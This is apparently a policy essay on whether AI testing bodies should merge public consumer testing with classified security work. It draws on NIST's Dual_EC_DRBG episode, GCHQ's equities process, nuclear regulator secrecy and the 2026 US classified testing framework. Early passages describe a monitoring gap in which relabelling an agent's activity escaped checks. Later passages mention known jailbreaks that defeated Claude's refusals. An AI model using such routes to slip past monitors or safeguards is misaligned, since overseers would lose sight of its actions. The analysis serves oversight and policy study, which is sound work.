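Perhaps a consumer programme needs the access and standing that security work brings. The US agreements cover assessment before and after release, so they could in principle extend to the products people use. NIST also describes its testing centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI, so a company that would ignore a letter from a charity would probably answer one from the centre.

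METR's work at Anthropic shows how access can help testers find faults. The monitoring system checked only activity labeled as Claude Code, the company's programming tool. METR could change one setting to relabel an agent's activity, and the system would not check it. METR described some of the faults it found as "highly non-obvious" to anybody without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A chatbot's age check could have a similar fault, and a tester with an ordinary account might never find it.

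A consumer team that relied on a company's goodwill for access would have more to lose by embarrassing the company. A legal right to demand access, like the EU AI Office's, removes much of the pressure to avoid embarrassing it.

Many consumer tests don't need special access, as Common Sense Media's work on Grok shows. Access would help a consumer programme that already had secure funding and its own right to publish to test more deeply, but it seems a poor reason to put a new programme under security officials.

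### Who would work there

Secret work limits whom an institution can hire. US security clearances go almost entirely to citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers in American AI. A clearance can also take months, and researchers may not want to wait.

People who want an academic career need publications under their own names, which a consumer programme could offer and a security programme often can't. If the two share staff, consumer work may help to recruit people who would refuse a wholly secret job. But people who have handled classified information often have to submit their later writing for review, so a security officer might have to read a report on homework chatbots before publication. That would delay the report and give outsiders another reason to wonder what had been removed. The institution could avoid this by giving the consumer programme its own uncleared staff,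 but it would then lose much of the benefit of shared expertise.

Experience at an AI company is useful for running either programme, but it also creates a conflict of interest. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to run CAISI. Tom's Hardware reported that he was out of the job after four days, citing a *Washington Post* account that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The next candidate may reasonably wonder whether giving up shares is worth it. Officials who can remove a director over his ties to a company can presumably also influence what the centre publishes about that company.

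The centre has stopped publishing its research, which won't attract people who want to publish, either. These are anecdotes about one troubled agency, though. The staffing argument rests mostly on people's incentives, and a better-run institution with steady political support might attract both kinds of researcher.

### Which tests get postponed

Even with fair publication rules and good staff, consumer work might get too little staff time. Security tests usually have a deadline because the developer wants to release its model. Consumer products are already on sale, so testers can always postpone that work. A manager who moves engineers to the urgent test can sensibly do so every time, and by the end of the year the consumer programme may have published almost nothing.

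A single security problem can occupy a whole team. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be embedded at developers continuously, but concede that there may be too few of them.

Merging the programmes could also help consumer work if a legislature paid for security tests and the consumer team could use the same computers and software. This is plausible because many politicians who won't fund a chatbot rating service will fund protection against biological weapons. The consumer team would still need a budget that managers couldn't divert in an emergency.

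Crowding-out also worsens the credibility problem, because lack of time is another innocent reason for silence. If the institute tests only half of the 100 products and withholds 10 of those results for security, there are 60 innocent gaps, as in the last row of the table, and silence about a product again implies only a 25% chance of failure. Managers can then hide failures among the untested products. An institute can easily prevent this if, before it knows any of the results, it publishes the list of products it will test.

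## Older agencies with secret and public duties

Some older agencies have long kept secrets while serving the public, so their records can test the argument. NIST took advice from the NSA on public encryption standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the public from inside an intelligence agency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the safety faults it finds at power plants but restricts access to its findings about their security.

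### The random-number generator from the NSA

NIST writes encryption standards for unclassified federal computers, and companies around the world use these standards too. In 2006 it published a standard for generating the unpredictable numbers from which computers make secret keys. One of the methods in the standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The NSA helps protect American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

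Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages. The worry about Dual_EC_DRBG concerned two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a set of points that mathematicians can add to one another, so multiplying P by a whole number s gives another point, sP. Calculating sP is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s. The suspected trapdoor would work like this:

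1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate.
2. It calculates sP and takes its next secret number from the result.
3. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output and try the possible values of the missing digits, one of which gives them sQ.
4. They multiply sQ by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, they now have the generator's next secret number and can predict everything that follows.

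The NSA supplied the recommended points P and Q, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation. If NIST had picked the points at random in a public procedure, nobody would have known d.

Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005. The following year, others showed that the output was slightly biased. Discarding more digits would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

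In September 2013 the press reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the press reports claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm, and in April 2014 it released a draft of the standard that omitted the algorithm.

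FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) says few people used the method because experts had long suspected it. But more than 50 validated products included it, and some versions of a software library sold by the company RSA used it by default.

### What the outside review found

NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and they recruited seven experts from Google, Microsoft, Visa, universities and a standards body. The committee published its report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, in 2014. One of the experts, Edward Felten of Princeton, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He also thought NIST had believed in good faith that there wasn't one.

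NIST's staff were short of time and had no specialist in elliptic curves, so they deferred to the NSA. They told the reviewers that they had considered whether they thought the method had a trapdoor, but should have considered whether to include a method that could have one. Felten argued that including the method would have been a mistake even if the NSA were innocent, because the possibility of a trapdoor put people off the standard.

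An older case shows why outsiders found the NSA's advice so hard to judge. In the 1970s the agency changed some internal tables in NIST's Data Encryption Standard without explanation, and many people suspected sabotage. Cryptographers eventually concluded that the new tables protected the standard against an attack unknown to academic researchers at the time. The NSA also argued for a shorter key, which made the standard weaker. For years, outsiders couldn't tell which of the two changes had strengthened the standard.

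After 2013, the suspicion spread to work that may have been sound. The NSA had supplied the starting numbers for 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for uses such as digital signatures. Nobody had found an attack on these curves, but Felten couldn't rule out a hidden weakness and recommended that NIST generate new curves in public.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology did not tell NIST to stop talking to the NSA, and the law at the time required the two to consult. It recommended that NIST:

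- be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary;
- employ more cryptographers and involve outside experts;
- document its decisions openly and use public competitions where appropriate;
- ask for changes to the consultation requirement wherever it hindered independent work.

Another of the experts, Vint Cerf of Google, wrote that the NSA must have no veto. A 1989 agreement had come close to giving it one, because either agency could send a dispute up as far as the president, and NIST could take no action until the dispute was resolved. A 2010 agreement dropped that procedure.

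The review depended partly on the NSA, which had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the seven experts could read it. NIST asked the NSA to hurry but had no control over the process. Felten submitted his assessment while some documents were still unavailable.

In response, NIST promised to publish every comment on its draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it (NIST, 2015). The agency also put an extra $6 million into cryptographic and related security work, planned an appeals procedure, and began revising its agreement with the NSA. These changes were sensible because NIST had lacked expertise and outsiders had no record of who asked for what.

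The episode supports the argument that secrecy in one place can damage trust in public work. But NIST and the NSA were already in separate departments, and this didn't prevent the problem because NIST still depended on the NSA's experts. The damage seems to have stayed mostly within cryptography, since companies still submit their software to NIST's face-recognition tests and advertise the results.

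### The software flaws that GCHQ keeps

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells companies and the public how to protect their computers. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, which sometimes wants to break into other people's computers. When GCHQ's analysts find an unknown flaw in a popular program, they can tell its maker, who can then fix it, or they can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a terrorist. If they keep it secret, criminals could discover it too.

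GCHQ (2018) published its rules for this choice, called the equities process, and admitted that it does not disclose every flaw. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which independently oversees the state's surveillance powers, checks how the process works. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes the bodies involved:

- The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence agencies.
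- The Equity Board includes people from other departments where necessary. Its chair usually comes from the NCSC.
- The Equities Oversight Committee, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process is working and can decide cases that the board passes up.

They start from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, keeping one secret requires "a clear and overriding national security benefit". In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, the NCSC's technical director says another possible reason for secrecy is that disclosure could sometimes make a product's users less safe.

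Some flaws never enter the process. Kevin Townsend, a technology journalist, reported that the NCSC will disclose any flaw that outsiders report to it. Without that rule, a researcher who found a hole in hospital software might hesitate to tell the NCSC in case GCHQ used it. The security exception therefore doesn't cover material that the public supplies, which makes the rule similar to giving a consumer programme its own publication rule. By contrast, flaws that Britain and the United States share with each other are not considered for disclosure at all, according to SecurityWeek.

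There is little evidence on whether firms and the public trust this arrangement, and it consists mostly of comments rather than surveys. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed publication but objected that nearly all the people deciding came from the intelligence community. SecurityWeek called the outcome "effectively an arbitrary intelligence agency decision" and noted that GCHQ didn't have to report publicly on it. Lawfare, however, reported that the NCSC had told Microsoft about a major flaw. This benefited Microsoft's customers, but one disclosure doesn't show how many other flaws GCHQ kept secret.

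The NCSC defends its place in GCHQ by arguing that leaving would make matters worse. Its statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, said the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but a separate NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened to them. This is plausible, given that the NCSC's chief executive chairs the top committee. The argument would be more convincing if GCHQ published how often the NCSC's view had prevailed over an intelligence officer's.

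IPCO's inspections are better evidence, because its inspectors see the secret material. In 2019 they found that GCHQ decided carefully about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned whether it was considering the total risk from all the flaws it kept secret. Individually reasonable decisions can still leave the public exposed to many unfixed flaws. IPCO also wanted better oversight by ministers. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022*, IPCO found that the process was "working effectively" and that evidence supported the decisions, but asked how the process covered flaws found by other public bodies. In December 2022 new regulations made IPCO's oversight of the process a legal duty, where it had previously been voluntary.

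The overseer also has limits. IPCO reported in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) that it took on the equities work without extra money, and that its budget for 2025–26 was about 4% lower than the year before. It warned that further cuts might mean fewer or shallower inspections. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the commissioner certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the government did not release them until September 2024. The dispute apparently did not concern software flaws, but it shows that even a legal overseer can wait a long time for a document. The Prime Minister also decides, after consulting IPCO, whether to publish its annual report in full.

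The NCSC has had no known scandal comparable to Dual_EC_DRBG. This counts in its favour, but less than it would for an open agency, because GCHQ would keep most of the evidence of a bad decision secret.

### How much the nuclear regulator withheld

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects America's civilian reactors. Its safety inspectors check equipment such as pumps and cooling systems, and its security inspectors check protections such as guards and alarms. Before 11 September 2001, the public could read most of the reports from both groups. The agency's own history, its *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008), and later accounts describe how that changed.

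| Date | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Almost all security findings and ratings, plant by plant, apart from protected details such as alarm layouts |
| From August 2004 | No security findings for any reactor. At certain nuclear-fuel facilities, no safety findings either |
| From April 2006 | A cover letter for each reactor security inspection, saying whether inspectors had found faults but not what they were |
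| 2007–2008 | Redacted versions of many of the safety documents from the fuel facilities |
| After a vote in June 2015 | Many other documents, including some on fire protection and emergency planning |

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, recalled that the agency had considered the danger when it designed its rating system in about 1999, and had concluded that the security ratings and short descriptions of findings posed no undue risk. It was reasonable to reconsider this after 2001, but the NRC also loosened its test for secrecy. Instead of covering information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant" benefit, the test now covered information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful". A determined official could apply the looser test to almost anything about a power plant.

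Secrecy meant to protect security then covered safety information too, most clearly at the fuel facilities. The NRC withheld all of their inspection results because the Energy Department had specific security concerns, so people living nearby could no longer read the safety reports.

The NRC's staff saw the cost within two years. Reyes (2006), in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*, told the commissioners that withholding security results made it hard to meet the agency's own goal of openness and kept the public out of its decisions. He set out several alternatives:

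- publish a letter saying that an inspection had taken place, but neither confirm nor deny that it had found faults;
- publish a letter saying whether inspectors had found faults, in which broad areas, and that the plant had corrected them or compensated for them;
- publish a redacted report once the plant had made permanent repairs.

Reyes recommended the letter that mentions faults, and thought it would give plants an extra incentive to improve. He estimated that the agency would issue about 160 security reports a year. The letters would require one extra full-time employee and the redacted reports about six, or more than a week of work per report. He also thought redaction would leave little of value. There was also a security problem, because a weakness that one plant had repaired might still exist at another.

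The commissioners agreed, and NRC (2006) announced the new letters that April. Under Reyes's plan, if a plant had only temporarily fixed a weakness that an attacker could exploit, the NRC would not reveal that the inspection had happened until the repair was permanent. Because inspection schedules were secret, attackers could not learn anything from a missing letter, but nobody outside could have noticed if officials delayed a letter for a bad reason.

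The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) numbers its policy papers in order. According to its *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2006*, a missing number means the commissioners agreed to withhold that paper, so readers can at least count how many were withheld.

Congress added another check by requiring an annual report on security inspections, with a classified version for itself and an unclassified version for the public. beSpacific, a law and technology blog, reported that the NRC carried out 298 security inspections at reactors in 2006, including 21 in which a mock attack force tested the plant's defences. The agency reported 73 findings, 67 of them of very low significance. People living near a reactor might learn from a cover letter that inspectors had made a finding there, but not how significant it was.

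Some of the withholding had more to do with poor administration than with security. *Audit of NRC's Process for Releasing Commission Decision Documents*, by the agency's inspector general, found in 2006 that nobody was responsible for checking which decision papers the law required the agency to release. Some secrecy may also have spared the industry embarrassment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Document Details the Secret History of Nuclear Industry Stonewalling After 9/11* discusses a paper, once marked as security-related, about how plant owners responded to orders to strengthen their defences. The group accuses the owners of stonewalling, a charge the public could not debate while the paper was secret.

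The NRC restored some of the rest only after outside pressure. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*, the group asked for the fire-protection and emergency-planning documents, and the NRC reassessed its whole policy. The commissioners voted unanimously to restore access, but almost 11 years after the blackout of August 2004.

### Who decides and who can check

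| | NIST, with the NSA | NCSC, inside GCHQ | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to withhold | NIST for its own papers, the NSA for its letters and comments | GCHQ, through panels in which the NCSC has a strong voice | The NRC's commissioners, within legal limits |
| Can outsiders check? | Anyone can study the published mathematics, but the NSA had to clear its correspondence | IPCO can inspect the decisions, and the public reads its summary | Congress and affected states receive more than the public, which gets letters and totals |
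| Does the public half have its own legal duty? | Yes, to write standards, but the law in 2014 also made NIST consult the NSA | Apparently not. The 2022 regulations provide for oversight, not disclosure | Yes. The law allows only the "minimum restrictions" needed on security details, and requires the annual report |

The NRC had the strongest legal duty to publish and still withheld all its reactor security findings for almost two years. The duty seems to have helped more in restoring openness afterward, because staff and critics could point to a written commitment and Congress could demand a report. NIST gained little from its legal independence until it had experts who could disagree with the NSA.

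The outcomes only partly match the prediction that the public half will lose its credibility. NIST's cryptographers suddenly lost a good deal of trust. The NRC's critics complained that it published too little, which is different from disbelieving the safety findings it did publish. There is too little evidence to judge the NCSC.

### What carries over to AI testing

A reactor's owner can't bar inspectors and keep its licence, and GCHQ doesn't need a company's permission to look for flaws in its software. American and British AI testers, however, need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. The nuclear and GCHQ cases are therefore little help in judging whether an AI institute would be lenient with a company to keep its access. They are a better guide to tests of open-weight models and of chatbots already on sale, or to a regulator that can demand access, like the EU's AI Office.

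GCHQ and the NSA also have a motive for secrecy that an AI institute may not share, because they can use the weaknesses they hide. An institute that tests for weapons knowledge has no obvious use for a chatbot that helps people make nerve gas. Cyber tests are closer to the GCHQ and NSA cases, because an intelligence agency that helps with the testing might want to use a model's hacking skills itself.

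NIST's mistake applies most directly to an AI institute. An institute with no weapons experts would have to accept another agency's test questions and marking, much as NIST accepted P and Q. Errors would also be harder to catch, because researchers found the possible trapdoor by studying a published standard and couldn't study a secret test.

Reactors run for decades, so a finding that the NRC releases years late may still matter to the people who live nearby. If an AI tester withheld every result until a permanent repair, as Reyes proposed for the worst security faults, the developer might replace the model before its users learned anything. But his warning about a weakness that survives at another plant also applies to AI, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on a competitor's model.

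## The United States: public reports and a classified framework

NIST and the NSA are again working in a field where outsiders have to take much on trust. Before President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in AI testing in June 2026, the US testing centre at NIST had published some of its results. The centre's record is the fullest available evidence of what happens to public reporting when security officials take more control of an AI testing body.

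### From American models to Chinese ones

The centre began by publishing results for American models by name. In 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published a report on each, in November and December, with results on biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also reported that publicly known methods of getting round Claude's refusals worked in most cases. Both reports came out after the models had launched, too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the models on the first day. But the reports named companies that had cooperated and included at least one unflattering finding.

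The later reports covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that December, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and Kimi K3 in July. Reports devoted to a single American model seem to have stopped after 2024.

CAISI still published some American scores, because it used American models for comparison. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, it gave that model 40.0% on a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 46.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On one mathematics test, the Chinese model narrowly beat both. These were independent results for two named American products, but both products were already on sale. The tables covered general ability and hacking exercises, not whether GPT-5 would help with a biological weapon or how easily its safeguards failed.

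The change of subject may have an innocent explanation. Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight models, so the centre could test them without asking anyone's permission, and assessing foreign systems is one of its official tasks. But an agency that wanted to avoid embarrassing its American partners would have published much the same list of reports, so the list doesn't show which motive mattered more.

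Most of the centre's work never reached the public. NIST announced in May 2026 that the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, but only a handful of them seem to have led to a public report.

### Is DeepSeek eight months behind?

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that secrecy can cause a dispute even when the test contains nothing dangerous. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's figures put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier.

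CAISI reached its figure by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI worked backwards from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities that fit best, and put them on a scale where 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and Opus 4.6 got 999. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, Opus would therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model of similar ability, which was GPT-5, and counted back to its release.

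The report gives separate scores on nine of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | −5 |
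| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

On average, DeepSeek scores slightly ahead of Opus on the first six benchmarks and about 16 points behind on the last three. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are the two held-out tests. CAISI built the hacking benchmark from exercises on a university's training platform and estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of them.

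These three benchmarks may also carry a disproportionate share of the weight. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. If it had used only the nine benchmarks in the table, the last three would have carried half the total weight, because two of them are alone in their field. The full calculation used 16 benchmarks, so their real share may be smaller.

The obvious objection is that outsiders can't reproduce the most important part of the test. They can't check whether PortBench's questions are fair, and CAISI, which wrote them, also has the job of promoting American AI. CAISI promised a fuller description of PortBench and its statistical method, but a description alone would not let outsiders run the test.

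CAISI hid the questions for the usual reason, to prevent contamination. To check that it was running the model properly, it reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score that DeepSeek had reported. It also said that it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which readers could have checked if it had published a fingerprint of the list beforehand. There is some evidence against national bias in the report, since it included the finding that DeepSeek was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks compared.

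The pattern in the table has at least three possible explanations. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, accidentally or deliberately. Several of the public tests may be too easy to separate good models, since nearly every mathematics score is above 90%. Or DeepSeek may be weaker at the skills the last three benchmarks measure. Only the first explanation involves unfairness, and the second and third would make the hidden tests more informative.

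Outsiders can help settle it. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 questions and could repeat that part. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's model and try it on fresh questions of the same kind. The eight-month figure is probably better evidence than DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, but it is an estimate that depends on what counts as ability.

### From voluntary agreements to classified benchmarks

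Four days after the DeepSeek report, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. They were renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships. NIST listed their purposes as sharing information, improving products voluntarily, and making sure the government understood AI capabilities and the international competition, but did not include informing the public.

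Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. NIST is consulted on the design. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives them even more discretion than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's loosened secrecy test did after 2001.

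The other was a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model they are building is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- help to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Trump did not order officials to classify the framework. He also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. The classified benchmarks cover only cyberattacks, so the order did not by itself classify biological or chemical testing.

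According to PBS, the White House said that developers would share their best hacking models so that the government could secure infrastructure and its own systems. It also said that it was not overseeing every new model, because that would harm free speech and innovation. Defense is a serious reason for early access, and for keeping particular weaknesses secret until somebody has repaired them. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the government would select models.

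### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models and work with other agencies. According to the same sources, White House officials also told it to take down the May announcement of the three agreements. Companies and newspapers already knew about the agreements, so removing the announcement could hardly have protected a secret.

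Nobody has published the instruction, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied it to the newspaper. A spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The sources offered a less technical explanation. They described a contest over control of model testing, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

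Not every company welcomed the end of public reports. OpenAI had been lobbying to preserve CAISI's power, and in the same month it proposed giving the centre more money and duties. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers will avoid a tester that publishes its results. However, OpenAI may have wanted a capable civilian tester more than it wanted published scores, and the centre's recent reports had been about OpenAI's Chinese competitors.

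Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser on 26 June. He welcomed the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that researchers and companies build on open findings, and that CAISI's reports had warned American firms about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He defended public reports mainly as a help to industry and to competition with China, and did not mention families, patients or other ordinary users of American chatbots.

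The reported halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The 60-day deadlines expired on 1 August, and the centre did not then resume regular reporting. Officials may think they are still implementing the order, but no end to the halt has been announced, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is temporary or a lasting policy.

### A framework that is unclassified and unpublished

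The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was ready. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classified the benchmarks and threshold but not the framework, which led many people to expect they could read it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

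What the public knows comes from people who attended briefings. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported their account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national-security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside it.
- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
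- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, instead of a single agency.

Another Axios article titled *Scoop* (September 2026) added that officials had not let company staff scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were relying largely on memory. The document included no process for reporting incidents to the public.

The secrecy makes little sense as a protection against gaming, because the developers who could game a test are the ones who have seen the framework. Those who have not seen it include legislators, researchers, allied governments and smaller companies. Secrecy will presumably also reduce participation in the voluntary scheme. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

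By leaving out open models, the framework appears to exclude the ones Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI (Fortune, 2026). The government can test those without a framework, but the result is an odd division in which reports on Chinese models are public while the rules for reviewing the strongest American models are secret.

The columnist in Semafor's *View* agreed that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, but doubted that there was much to hide yet. He thought the real value of early access was a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which any government would want to keep private.

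*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an essay in Homeland Security News Wire, makes a more useful distinction. It accepts that officials should classify details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether a company was approved because its model was safe or because it had friends in the administration. The same doubt arises when the government acts against a company.

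That had already happened. On 12 June, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Some "trusted partners" got Mythos 5 back before everyone else, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The complaint is one side's account in a lawsuit, but a customer facing a decision like this would want to know what the testers had found.

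### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the abuse of government power, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September. It requested the text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but said explicitly that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

Its lawyers argued that the information would soon be useless because developers release new models every few weeks or months. By the time an ordinary lawsuit ended, officials would have reviewed several more models under rules the public could not see. In the complaint, they also contrasted the government's silence with the long public reports on the Hugging Face attack, which appeared within about six weeks. Independent researchers could not tell whether the government's review tested for that kind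 of failure.

The suit quickly led the government to release documents, and by 15 September it had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes critically about AI, looked through them. He reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that they showed little except that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had been part of the discussion.

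The government gave a fuller answer on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents despite its September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists each withheld record and the government's legal ground for withholding it.

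| Record | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

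Several of these grounds also arise in weapons testing. The messages identify organisations cleared for early access to a powerful model, and the government said it took the names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. An attacker might also want to know which organisations have such a model. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the names, but the government could still publish how many partners there were or how it chose them.

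The grounds for withholding the framework itself are harder to accept. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Yet a White House official had treated the framework as unclassified in August, and company staff had seen it in a meeting. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified it later. If only a few of its seven pages draw on the classified threshold, one would expect the government to release the others, but it said it could not separate out anything fit for publication.

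The exemption for deliberation and legal advice protects officials' ability to argue frankly before they decide. It is unrelated to hazards, classified sources, trade secrets or gaming. This is a plausible reason to withhold a draft order, but a weaker one to withhold a finished framework. The government cited the draft order as its record of the scheme's legal basis, so the exemption also kept that basis from the public.

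Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed. A judge can inspect withheld records privately, so there is at least one outside check on the government's reasons, though it is slow. So far, the case resembles the nuclear regulator's, where secrecy about weaknesses in a plant's defences spread to papers about fire protection. Here, secrecy spread from the benchmarks, which the president had ordered officials to classify, to the rules of a voluntary programme.

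### What still came out

The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (8 November) says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is nearly right, but at least three publications connected with the centre appeared after June.

| Publication | Method or result | Who published it | What readers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 cyber assessment, 23 July, updated 12 August | Result | The centre, with the UK institute | Scores for a named Chinese model |
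| DualChem, October | Result, from a new test | Scale AI, in partnership with the centre | Overall scores, but none of the 600 questions |
| Draft guidance on uplift studies, 24 November | Method | NIST | The whole draft, open for comment |

The draft came out after the AP story, and it gives advice on how to run a study but reports no findings about any model. DualChem reports results, but Scale AI is a private company. The Kimi K3 assessment is the real exception, because the centre put its own name on a test of a named model six weeks after the reported instruction.

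CAISI (2026) and the British institute tested Kimi K3 in two ways. In ExploitBench, a public benchmark, a model must turn 41 known weaknesses in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

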